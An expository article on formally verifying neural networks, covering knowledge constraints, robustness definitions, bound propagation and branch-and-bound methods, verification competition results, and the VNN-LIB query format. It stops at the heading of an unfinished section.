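# Formal verification of knowledge constraints in AI systems, and what robustness certificates leave unproved

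## Knowledge constraints and how a verifier checks them

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or circuit has a stated property. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a routine for computing factorials always stops and gives the right number. He broke the routine into single instructions, proved a small fact about each, and combined them. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, starts from that proof and treats a neural network as another program, a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple functions to which the same style of argument applies.

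Turing could compare his routine with the mathematical definition of a factorial, but nobody has a mathematical definition of recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi, which is why people train networks for such tasks. Researchers therefore cannot prove that these networks are fully correct, and they prove partial properties instead. The most studied property is local robustness, which means that the output stays the same for every input within a given distance of one given input. In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) judge that the field still centres on local robustness. Their paper presents an open-source tool for writing and checking richer properties.

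Specifying local robustness requires almost no knowledge of the subject matter, but the people who use a model often know a good deal about it. A surgeon expects that the risk of an operation does not fall as the patient's age rises, and a physicist expects that energy is not created from nothing. Whether robustness tools can also prove that a model respects such knowledge depends on how the knowledge is written down and how a verifier checks it.

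### Five forms of constraint

A knowledge constraint is a statement about the domain that people can make without looking at the training data, and that the model's outputs must satisfy. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) defines constraints more formally as limits on which outputs can meaningfully go with each input. The survey is mostly about training, and covers methods that use constraints to raise accuracy, learn from less data, or build networks that comply by design. Verification checks whether a trained model satisfies the constraints.

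Such constraints take several forms. The first four examples below follow Albarghouthi's, with small changes.

- An inequality: a network drives a robot in a factory, and the speed it commands must never exceed a limit.
- An equation: a network predicts the next state of a frictionless pendulum, and the energy after the step must equal the energy before it.
- A comparison of two inputs: a network estimates surgical risk, and of two patients who differ only in age, the older must not get the lower estimate.
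- A requirement over time: a network follows footballers on video, and must not place a player on the right side of the pitch in one frame and on the left in the next.
- A rule about a concept: every picture that shows a shark must get the label "fish".

A trained network almost never satisfies an equation exactly, so in practice a verifier checks that the two sides differ by no more than a set tolerance.

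The shark rule in the list is hard to verify because it starts from what the picture shows, and nobody has a formula over pixels for that. Giunchiglia and colleagues write a similar rule, "if shark, then fish", in which both words stand for outputs of the network. A verifier can check their version because it only relates two numbers that the network computes. But a network that labels every shark a bicycle also satisfies it, because the "if" part is never true.

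### The claim and its negation

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, give the general form of the claim. For a network f, a bounded set of inputs C and a set of permitted outputs P:

for all x in C, f(x) is in P.

For the robot, C contains every sensor reading that can occur, and P contains every speed up to the limit. Local robustness also fits this form, with C as a small region around one image. When the permitted output depends on the input, as with the pendulum, one can append a copy of the input to the output and let P constrain the pair. To compare two patients, one can run two copies of the network side by side and treat their inputs as one longer input.

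The methods are less general than the form. Bunel and colleagues consider only piecewise linear networks, which divide the input space into regions and compute a linear function on each, and properties that combine linear inequalities with "and" and "or". The energy of a pendulum includes the square of its angular velocity, so even this schoolbook example is outside their scope. Albarghouthi notes that the best known algorithms for formulas with polynomials take doubly exponential time in the worst case, and that no algorithm can decide every formula with functions such as the cosine or the exponential.

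A verifier proves a rule indirectly, by searching for a counterexample. It takes a query made up of the network, conditions on the input, and conditions that describe a forbidden output, and any input that meets all the conditions is a counterexample. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the problem this way, with the answer "no" if such an input exists and "yes" otherwise. To prove that the rule holds for every input in C, the verifier must show that no counterexample exists, not just fail to find one.

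To check a single linear rule, which requires a weighted sum of the outputs to be at least b, Bunel and colleagues add a last layer that computes the sum minus b and look for its minimum over C. If the minimum is negative, the input that produces it breaks the rule, and if it is positive, the rule holds throughout C by at least that margin.

In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) list three verdicts a verifier can return: holds, violated and unknown. They call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verdict is "holds". A complete verifier never returns "unknown", and every violation it reports is real. A verifier that is sound, complete and guaranteed to stop always gives the right answer. Many useful tools are sound but incomplete.

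### A worked example

Most of the networks that verifiers handle use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with two such units,

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between 0 and 1,

and the rule f(x) ≥ 0. A person can see that the rule holds. Up to x = 0.5 the second unit gives zero and the output equals x; beyond that point the two units grow together and the output stays at 0.5. A verifier has to get there by a mechanical procedure that would also work on thousands of units.

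Bound propagation requires the least computation of these procedures. It computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain every value each unit can take. The simplest version uses intervals. Since x lies in [0, 1], so does ReLU(x). The input of the second unit, x − 0.5, lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so its output lies in [0, 0.5]. The lower bound of f(x) is the first unit's lowest output minus the second's highest, 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the upper bound is the first unit's highest output minus the second's lowest, 1 − 0 = 1. This gives [−0.5, 1] for f(x).

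This result is sound because it contains the true range [0, 0.5], but it does not settle whether the rule holds. The lower bound of −0.5 comes from pairing ReLU(x) = 0, which needs x = 0, with ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0.5, which needs x = 1. No single input gives both values, but interval arithmetic does not track that the two units share an input. Albarghouthi gives a minimal example in which a network computes x − x on [0, 1], and interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1] even though the output is always 0.

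Now split the input range at 0.5 and repeat the calculation on each half.

| Piece | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0] | [0, 0.5] |
| 0.5 to 1 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] |

Neither range goes below zero, and the two pieces cover every permitted input. That is a complete proof of the rule.

The method is branch and bound. A verifier keeps a list of input regions, takes one, and computes a lower bound on the output there. If the bound satisfies the rule, it drops the region. If it finds an actual input with a forbidden output, it stops and reports a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the region and puts the parts back on the list.

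The number of splits needed depends heavily on where the verifier makes them. A split at 0.25 would have settled the left piece but left the right one with the range [−0.25, 1], which would have required more splits. The split at 0.5 is enough on its own because the second unit switches on there. In larger networks the best split isn't known in advance, and *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the rules of thumb that verifiers use. Under one common rule, the verifier solves a quick approximation of the problem for each candidate split and picks the one with the best score.

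Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Suppose the input z of a unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, so that its sign is undecided. A straight line drawn from the ReLU curve at l to the curve at u lies on or above the curve everywhere between, which gives

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Planet, an early verifier by Ehlers, uses this bound. In the example, l is −0.5 and u is 0.5, so the second unit is at most x/2, and f(x) is at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative on [0, 1]. The proof therefore needs no split. Reluplex, another early verifier by Katz and colleagues, replaces the sloping line with the flat cap ReLU(z) ≤ u. That gives f(x) ≥ x − 0.5, so the lower bound on [0, 1] is again −0.5. A tighter bound takes more computation but reduces the number of splits, and much of the engineering in this field consists of balancing the two.

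Splitting the input is not by itself a complete method. The network also satisfies f(x) ≤ 0.5, but on any piece from a to b in the right half, interval arithmetic gives the upper bound b − (a − 0.5), which is 0.5 plus the width of the piece. Halving the pieces halves the excess but never removes it, so a verifier that relied on intervals alone would keep splitting forever.

A verifier can resolve this by treating the second unit's on and off states as separate cases and keeping the exact equation in each. When the unit is off, f(x) = x with x at most 0.5. When it is on, f(x) = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Each case is a linear problem that can be solved exactly with linear programming, the standard technique for optimising under linear constraints. A ReLU network has finitely many on-off patterns, so the search must end.

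### Exact encodings for general-purpose solvers

An existing solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) can handle the same case distinction by deciding whether a formula that mixes logic with arithmetic has a solution. Albarghouthi encodes a unit with input z and output y as two implications: if z > 0 then y = z, and if z ≤ 0 then y = 0. In the example, the first unit simply returns x, since x is never negative. The solver looks for an x in [0, 1] with x − y < 0, where y is the second unit's output, which would break the rule. If y = 0, then x would have to be negative. If y = x − 0.5, then 0.5 would have to be negative. Both cases are impossible, so the formula has no solution and the rule holds.

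A general SMT solver may check many combinations of active and inactive ReLU units one by one. Reluplex delays this case splitting by first solving the linear part of the problem without the ReLU conditions. It then repairs the conditions that the solution violates, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it too many times.

Mixed-integer programming, which is linear optimisation with some variables restricted to whole numbers, replaces the implications with a switch d that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. Bunel and colleagues take their version from Tjeng and Tedrake:

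y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

Setting d = 0 forces y to zero, and setting d = 1 forces y to equal z. Bound propagation supplies the numbers l and u. In the example, the last two conditions become y ≤ 0.5d and y ≤ x − 0.5d. If d can take fractional values, adding the two conditions gives y ≤ x/2, the same sloping line that Planet uses.

The smallest value of x − y under these conditions is 0, at x = 0, so the rule holds with no margin. A query for an output "at most zero" instead of "below zero" would therefore return x = 0 as a counterexample, although that input obeys the rule.

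Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet, which came out of research on SMT, are both forms of branch and bound, and that better bounds and splits made verification almost a hundred times faster than the previous best. A later paper, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), added a way to choose which ReLU to split that works on convolutional networks and high-dimensional inputs, where earlier methods often failed. *Lookahead Branching* also describes today's leading complete verifiers as branch and bound, both the SMT solvers and the tools that propagate bounds on graphics processors. Hybrid tools are also common, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes three, MIPVerify, RefineZono and RefinePoly, that first compute bounds with a fast method and then refine them with mixed-integer programming.

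### Why the cost grows

The verifier needs to split a unit only if its sign is undecided. In the example, the input range fixes the sign of the first unit, which leaves one undecided unit and two cases. With s undecided units there can be 2^s cases, or about 10^15 for fifty units. According to *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), a fixed number of bound-propagation passes takes time proportional to the number of weights, and complete verification multiplies that time by up to 2^s.

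The paper presents the exponential growth as unavoidable for any complete method. That depends on an assumption that most computer scientists hold but nobody has proved, that problems of this class have no fast algorithm. Under that assumption, *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) finds the same difficulty in ReLU networks only four units wide. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that small random changes to all the weights do not remove it, so the hard cases do not depend on exact weight values.

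Violations are easier to check than proofs, because a proof has to exclude every on-off pattern. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) describes the standard argument for establishing a violation, which is to guess the pattern and the condition that fails, then solve one linear program.

These are worst cases, and branch and bound usually discards large groups of patterns together. In 2021 Albarghouthi estimated that exact methods could handle around a hundred thousand ReLUs, a small number compared with the leading networks even then. Developers can also train a network so that most of its units keep one sign over the inputs of interest. For knowledge constraints, though, the size of C matters most. A tiny region around one photograph fixes the sign of many units, but a rule that must hold for every patient, or every state of a machine, covers wide input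 ranges that leave more units undecided. The same network can therefore be easy to verify for robustness at a point and very hard to verify for a rule about its whole domain.

### Proof, testing and statistical guarantees

Testing runs the network on chosen inputs. Every failure it finds is real, but Bunel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". For example, adding three ReLU units to the two-unit network can create a narrow dip in its output, so that f(x) falls below zero only on a stretch of width 0.0001. Three thousand inputs drawn uniformly at random from [0, 1] would miss the dip about three times in four. A complete verifier would find it because it works from the network's weights, and four undecided units allow at most sixteen cases.

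A verifier without access to the weights has no such shortcut. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that sees only inputs and outputs must, in the worst case, try about as many inputs as the domain contains, because any untried input could violate the constraint. For text, a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces already gives 125 trillion sequences of length three.

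A statistical guarantee only limits how often a rule is likely to fail. If 3,000 independent random inputs all obey the rule, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 0.1% of inputs drawn in the same way. The network with the dip fails on 0.01% of inputs, so it usually passes such a test, and the conclusion is then correct. This may be enough for film recommendations, but it is a poor guarantee where a single failure could kill people or where someone is deliberately looking for the dip. It also no longer holds when inputs come from a different source. Some methods combine sampling with proof. Wurm cites one by Pham and Sun that certifies that no hidden trigger of a given shape manipulates a classifier at more than a stated rate.

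A proof rests on assumptions, the first of which is that the verifier works. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests this with networks that contain deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any verdict of "holds" is wrong. It revealed bugs in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, so a tool can evidently be unsound even when its algorithm is sound.

What a verifier checks can also differ from the program that runs. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round, and Albarghouthi cites work in which networks proved robust over the real numbers may not be robust in bit-level arithmetic. Alberti and colleagues point out that engineers often rescale inputs before passing them to a network, outside the file that the verifier reads. The proof may then apply a limit written in metres per second to a different quantity.

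## What a robustness certificate for an image classifier proves

Nobody can define a cat in terms of pixels, so researchers who verify image classifiers use an example instead of a definition. They take one labelled photograph of a cat, assume that it still shows a cat after any very small change to its pixels, and require the classifier to give the same label under all such changes.

Security was another reason to start there. Szegedy and colleagues had discovered adversarial examples, inputs deliberately changed slightly to make a network misclassify them, and research on attacks and defences grew quickly afterwards. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) survey 39 works on verifying robustness and write that research on verifying properties of deep networks began with robustness.

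### Definitions of robustness

Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, write the standard property for an image x* and a radius ε as follows:

for all x, if dist(x*, x) ≤ ε, then class(x) = class(x*).

The distance is usually the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single value in the image. Other norms count the changed values (L0), add up the sizes of the changes (L1) or take the ordinary Euclidean distance (L2). With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an L∞ radius of 1/255 lets every red, green and blue value change by up to one of the usual 255 steps, all at the same time. Meng and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen radius can make the result meaningless. If the radius is too small, we learn little from the proof about how robust the network is, and if it is too large, the altered image may deserve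 a different label.

This property suits existing verifiers well. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest, so with ten classes the verifier must prove nine linear comparisons between scores. An L∞ neighbourhood is a box, which is the kind of input set bound propagation starts from.

"Robust" has several meanings, though, and the differences matter in practice. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four definitions. In the table, f(x) is the network's output and y is the correct class.

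| Definition | Condition on every x within ε of x* |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | y has the highest score |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x*‖ |
| Strong classification robustness | the network gives y a probability above η |

Classification robustness requires the correct label throughout the neighbourhood of x*, whereas the formula from Afzal and colleagues requires only the class the network gives to x*. A network that labels every image in the neighbourhood of a cat picture "truck" satisfies the formula but does not have classification robustness.

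Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL. The converse fails because standard robustness allows the output to change by as much as δ between two almost identical inputs. Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is above 0.5, since no other class can have a higher probability. With η = 0.4 the implication fails, because another class could have a probability of 0.5. Standard robustness does not guarantee that the predicted class stays the same. If the two highest scores are 5.1 and 5.0, a small change in each can reverse their order.

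Casadio and colleagues measured how much these definitions differ in practice, using small networks with 100 ReLU units. They trained the networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and on a set of German traffic signs, then used the verifier Marabou to find the share of test images on which each property holds. After ordinary training, classification robustness held for 1.5% of the clothing images and 0.5% of the traffic signs. Training for Lipschitz robustness raised these shares to 34% and 4.5%. The networks trained this way had standard robustness on 100% and 97% of the images, but Lipschitz robustness on none. Every ReLU network satisfies the Lipschitz condition for some L, so the last result means only that these networks' outputs changed faster than the chosen L allowed. Depending on the definition, the clothing network was robust on all of its test images, a third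 of them, or none.

Random testing would have missed most of this. When Casadio and colleagues sampled inputs at random from the same neighbourhoods, they measured 100% for standard robustness and over 98% for strong classification robustness. They also point out that some images are already ambiguous, and that a small change to one of these should ideally change its class.

All of these definitions are local, because each concerns only the inputs near one image. A strict global version would require any two inputs within ε of each other to have the same class. Only a classifier that assigns every input the same class can satisfy this, so no useful classifier does. If a network labels one picture "cat" and another "dog", the class must change at some point along a straight line from the first to the second, taken in steps shorter than ε. The two pictures on either side of that step are within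 ε of each other but have different classes.

A global Lipschitz bound avoids the problem because it limits how fast the scores can change but still allows the class to change. It also gives a certificate for each image with almost no extra computation. If the highest score leads the next by a margin m, and the difference between any two scores changes by at most L per unit of distance, then no input closer than m/L can have a different class. With m = 0.6 and L = 20, this safe radius is 0.03. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks built to have such bounds, calls the radius itself a "certificate". It distinguishes certification, which returns a safe radius for each input, from verification, which needs a separate algorithm to check a given property.

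### Results from the verification competition

The yearly competition VNN-COMP is the best public record of what verifiers can prove about image classifiers. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost. The results below are for α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, and come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

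| Benchmark | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| CORA (digits and small photos) | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 180 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| ResNets on CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| ResNet on TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
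| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

For the vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, the benchmark excludes every image for which a standard attack found a counterexample and every image that a fast verifier could already handle. The 125 proofs therefore come from moderately hard cases, all at a radius of 1/255. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets also exclude easy cases. Because of this selection, the "proved" column does not show the share of images on which a typical network is robust.

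The transformers have only two or three layers and three attention heads, because their designers kept them small enough to verify. The designers also replaced one type of internal normalisation with a simpler one and trained the models to resist attacks. The models classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

VGG16 has roughly 2,000 times as many parameters, yet the winning tool settled every case. The size of the input sets partly explains this. Some VGG16 properties let a single pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input values change. Changing one pixel leaves few units undecided, however many parameters the network has. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor measure of what a tool has achieved.

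The traffic-sign results are the least encouraging. All or most of the weights in these networks are restricted to +1 and −1, so the networks need little enough computation to run in a car. The benchmark contains nine cases at each of five radii, from 1 to 15 units of pixel value. The winning tool left two cases undecided and found counterexamples for the rest, so at least seven of the nine cases at the smallest radius have one.

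Other benchmarks replace the box of pixel changes with something closer to physical events. In MetaRoom, an indoor robot's camera moves or turns by only a tiny amount, on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. α,β-CROWN proved 94 of 100 cases and found counterexamples for five, with networks of up to 7.4 million parameters.

Some claimed proofs were wrong. The 2025 organisers had found that rounding differs between computers, so they scored the tools twice, once with no tolerance when replaying counterexamples and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With no tolerance, a tool called NNV came first on CIFAR-100 with 190 claimed proofs. With the tolerance, 19 of these conflicted with counterexamples, and NNV came last. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors. Every case in SoundnessBench contains a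 hidden counterexample, so any claimed proof is false. NeuralSAT reported 12 such proofs and CORA 18, while α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples.

The organisers changed this rule for 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a property can hold exactly but fail once a tolerance relaxes the conditions, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. A counterexample must now lie strictly inside the stated input set. If its output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample cannot refute another tool's proof.

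Eleven teams entered thirteen tools, and the organisers presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July 2026. α,β-CROWN won again, ahead of the newcomer Vibecheck and the French tool PyRAT. The competition again used the image sets for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, VGG16 and the small vision transformers, so this part of it still requires proofs about the neighbourhoods of selected pictures.

### Robust models that break rules

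A classifier for a car's camera that answers "no danger" to every image is robust around every image at every radius, because its answer never changes. It even has the strict global robustness that no useful classifier can have, but it breaks every rule that requires a warning.

A stricter measure, often called certified accuracy, is the share of images that the classifier labels both correctly and robustly. *Lipschitz Thinking* notes that at radius zero this equals ordinary accuracy. Certified accuracy can still be high for a classifier that ignores its input. If 98% of the test images show an empty road, the constant classifier that always answers "empty road" has a certified accuracy of 98% at any radius, and the 2% it mislabels are the images the rule was written for.

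A model could receive the distance to an obstacle in metres, with the rule that it must never answer "carry on" when the distance is ten metres or less. Suppose that at those distances it answers "brake" if the third decimal is even and "swerve" if it is odd. The model never breaks the rule, but its answer changes every millimetre, so no input in that range has a robustness certificate at a radius of one millimetre. The rule is too weak to describe good driving, but the example shows that a rule can be proved for every input even when robustness at that radius fails at every input the rule covers.

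Robustness and rule-following are therefore logically independent, so proving one does not prove the other. A robustness certificate is about whether the model's answers agree with each other or with one known label, while a rule is about whether they agree with something people know about the road.

An ordinary network that has learned what pedestrians look like probably also gives fairly stable answers when pictures of pedestrians are changed slightly. But this is an empirical expectation about training, and a verifier does not prove it.

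### How much of the input space certificates cover

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A certificate at radius 1/255 covers a box with sides of length 2/255, whose volume is

(2/255)^3072 ≈ 10^−6468

of the whole input cube. Even if a verifier proved robustness for all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, the certificates together would cover at most about 10^−6464 of the cube.

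This number makes the coverage look worse than it is, because nearly every point in the cube is coloured static that no camera will produce, and how a classifier labels static doesn't matter. Each box also contains far more pictures than anyone could test one by one. If every value may stay the same, rise by one step or fall by one step, the box contains 3^3072 digital pictures, more than 10^1465.

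The more important figure is the share of real photographs that the certificates cover, which is probably also close to zero, because two photographs of the same scene usually differ by far more than one step per value. If the light gets 2% brighter, a pixel value of 200 becomes 204 and the new picture lies outside the box. So a certificate at this radius covers one photograph and copies that a person could hardly tell from it. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, the designers of a control benchmark in the 2025 competition similarly write that most existing benchmarks check either small sets around data samples or only part of the possible states.

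Coverage becomes realistic when few quantities vary. In a MetaRoom case that lets the camera move a hundredth of a millimetre either way along one axis, 50,000 such intervals would cover a metre of travel. A cluster of computers could verify that many, at least for one room with everything else held still.

For a model with a few numerical inputs, robustness certificates can prove a rule that requires class k everywhere in some region. If certified boxes cover the whole region and the model gives class k at the centre of each box, then it gives class k throughout the region. With five inputs scaled from 0 to 1 and a radius of 0.01, each box is 0.02 wide, so covering the full range takes 50 boxes per input, or 50^5 = 312.5 million in total. A verifier that settled a thousand boxes per second would finish in under four days. A sixth input would extend this to about six months, and a seventh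 to about 25 years.

The method works only for rules that require one particular class. Neighbouring boxes share the inputs on their common face, so two certified neighbours must have the same class. If the rule permits either "brake" or "swerve" and the model switches between them somewhere in the region, the boxes that contain the switch cannot be certified, even though the model satisfies the rule. Verifying the rule directly and using branch and bound to choose the boxes is usually better, because the boxes can be large where the model is far from a forbidden class and small only where it is close to one.

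The method fails at an earlier step for rules about what an image shows. Checking that the boxes cover every picture of a pedestrian requires a description of all such pictures. Robustness became popular because nobody has such a description.

### Properties that include confidence

The standard property treats all changes of class alike. Afzal and colleagues show why this can be too strict. One of their networks classified a CIFAR-10 picture as a horse with 86% confidence. It classified an altered version, within a radius of 16/255, as a deer, but with only 24% confidence, against 20% for horse. All counterexamples around the original picture had similarly low confidence. If the rest of the system ignores uncertain answers or passes them to a person, such a change may do no harm.

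Their relaxed robustness therefore accepts a change of class if the network's confidence in the new class stays below a threshold τ:

for all x, if dist(x*, x) ≤ ε, then class(x) = class(x*) or confidence(x) < τ.

With a threshold of 80%, the verifier could prove this property for the horse. Strong robustness is stricter and also forbids a large drop in confidence when the class stays the same. A network whose confidence in a ship dropped from 96% to 22% would fail it. A third variant, top-k robustness, allows the k highest-ranked classes to change order as long as they remain the same k classes.

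The difficulty is that confidence comes from the softmax function, which divides the exponential of one score by the sum of the exponentials of all scores, and most verifiers want linear conditions. Afzal and colleagues replace the confidence condition with a condition on the lead d of the highest score over the second. The confidence is certainly below b per cent if

d < −ln(100/b − 1).

For b = 80, the right-hand side is ln 4, or about 1.39. The replacement is sound, because any answer with a smaller lead has less than 80% confidence. But it is not exact, because with ten classes, an answer with a lead of 1.39 can have a confidence as low as 31% if the other nine classes have equal scores. The verifier may therefore report a counterexample that does not violate the original property.

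The combined condition still mixes "and" with "or", which many tools handle poorly. Afzal and colleagues solve this by adding layers to the network that compute whether the condition holds. For two numbers a and b, ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) is positive exactly when at least one of them is positive, which gives an "or". ReLU(−a) + ReLU(−b) is zero exactly when neither is negative, which gives an "and". An extra step turns a zero into a positive number so that conditions can be nested, but it introduces a small error. The verifier then only has to check the sign of one output, and any tool that can read the extended network will work. They tested this on 8,870 benchmarks, with networks of up to 138 million parameters, and report that it clearly outperformed earlier special-purpose encodings.

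The standard, relaxed, strong and top-k robustness properties don't show that a classifier follows rules. A classifier that always answers "no danger" with 99% confidence satisfies all four around every image. High confidence doesn't show that the answer is correct, because confidence is one of the network's own outputs and can be high when the answer is wrong.

Affinity robustness, an earlier idea that fits into the same framework, does use some domain knowledge. It allows the class to change within a group of related classes that people choose in advance. If "brake" and "swerve" were in one group, the erratic car from the earlier example would count as robust at distances safely below ten metres.

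### Robustness as a necessary minimum

Despite these objections, robustness matters because a classifier cannot be correct without it. If two pictures show the same thing and the classifier gives them different labels, at least one label is wrong. People can establish this error just by agreeing that the pictures show the same thing, which is easy when they can hardly tell them apart. The 43 counterexamples for traffic signs reveal errors in this way, at least at the smaller radii, even though no one has defined what a stop sign looks like.

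The argument applies only when the correct label is constant within the radius, which excludes ambiguous images and large radii. It also shows that robustness is necessary for giving the one correct label, but a weaker rule that permits several answers does not require it. For most image classifiers, however, people want the one correct label, and a network whose label changes after an invisible alteration does not always give it.

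Robustness is also unusually easy to check. The check requires an image, a radius and the network. No expert has to formulate a rule, and there is little room to argue about what the rule means. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, except in borderline cases where rounding matters. This makes it possible to compare a dozen tools on the same cases every year. The winning techniques combine fast bound propagation with branch and bound, and they can also handle other linear properties.

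Poor coverage matters less if a system computes a radius for each photograph as it arrives, instead of relying on certificates for old test images. If an attacker has altered the photograph by less than that radius, the classifier would have given the original the same label. With a global Lipschitz bound, computing the radius takes one run of the network and a division. A complete verifier can be much slower, and the competition allows it 100 seconds for each image given to the miniature vision transformers.

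## Which constraints the query language VNN-LIB can state

A verifier can check a rule only if it is written in a language the verifier reads. For most tools that language is VNN-LIB, the format of the yearly competition. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) explains that VNN-LIB builds on ONNX, a file format for trained networks, and SMT-LIB, the language of general-purpose SMT solvers. The network is in an ONNX file, and a second file contains the conditions on its inputs and outputs.

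VNN-LIB may permit rules that no verifier handles well and exclude rules that some verifier could handle. The competition also matters, because developers prepare their tools for the kinds of query it scores. Descriptions of VNN-LIB often confuse what the language can state, what verifiers can handle and what the competition scores, so some of them contradict each other.

### A query in version 1.0

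Demarchi and colleagues use a network that acts as a car's cruise control. Its inputs are the car's speed, the relative speed of the car ahead and the distance between them, and its output is an acceleration, which must stay between −3 and 1. As a competition query, the rule looks like this:

```
; Conditions on the input
(assert (and (>= X0 0.0) (<= X0 50.0)))
(assert (and (>= X1 -50.0) (<= X1 50.0)))
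(assert (and (>= X2 0.0) (<= X2 150.0)))
; Forbidden output
(assert (or (< Y0 -3.0) (> Y0 1.0)))
```

Text after a semicolon is a comment, and each "assert" adds a condition. Operators come before their arguments, so (<= X0 50.0) means X0 ≤ 50. Names beginning with X are inputs, and names beginning with Y are outputs. The first assertion limits the speed to between 0 and 50, the second limits the relative speed to between −50 and 50, and the third limits the distance to at most 150. The last describes a forbidden acceleration, below −3 or above 1. Values that satisfy every assertion are a counterexample.

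It is easy to write a VNN-LIB file that states the opposite of the intended constraint. The formula in the paper by Demarchi and colleagues lists the permitted accelerations, but the competition treats a file as the description of a counterexample. If someone copied the permitted range into a competition file, the verifier would search for permitted accelerations and report them as violations. The paper also gives the range inconsistently, as −3 to 1 in the formula and −1 to 3 in the sentence explaining it, and a verifier would check either version without reporting an error.

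### What version 1.0 permits

Published accounts disagree about which constraints version 1.0 can state. Alberti and colleagues write that it restricts specifications to conjunctions of linear constraints, meaning constraints joined by "and". Kaulen and colleagues describe the competition's specifications as conjunctions joined by "or". According to Afzal and colleagues, the format supports any combination of linear constraints with "and" and "or". Version 1.0 never had an official grammar that could settle the matter. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers implemented incompatible variants as a result.

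The broadest account describes VNN-LIB best. Demarchi and colleagues use SMT-LIB for the conditions, which allows "and" and "or" to be nested freely, and they recommend a disjunction when a rule has several safe zones. The formula from Alberti and colleagues describes the rule, but the query contains the rule's negation. An output violates a conjunction if it violates any one of the conditions, so even the restricted rules of Alberti and colleagues lead to queries with an "or", like the last line of the cruise-control example.

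Even the restriction to linear constraints probably comes more from how VNN-LIB is used than from the language itself. Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0, and these include multiplication.

Kaulen and colleagues describe the format the competition used in 2025. The format loses little in principle, because one can rewrite any nesting of "and" and "or" as a list of alternatives, but the list can become very long. Twenty conditions of the form "a or b", joined by "and", become 2^20 alternatives, more than a million.

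Most VNN-LIB files in use are much simpler than the language allows. *TorchVNNLIB*, a program that converts these files to a faster format, recognises five common structures that account for about 90% of real files. Verifiers have developed to suit these simpler files, and Afzal and colleagues note that most are optimised for output conditions with a single "and" or a single "or".

Within these limits, version 1.0 can express some knowledge constraints. One benchmark in the 2025 competition, from the aerospace company Collins, tested networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Some of its rules require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the sensor readings lie in given ranges. The cruise-control rule has the same form. A tool that can read the format may still not be able to handle every benchmark written in it. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT attempted all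 25 benchmarks that year, while CORA attempted nine.

### What version 2.0 adds

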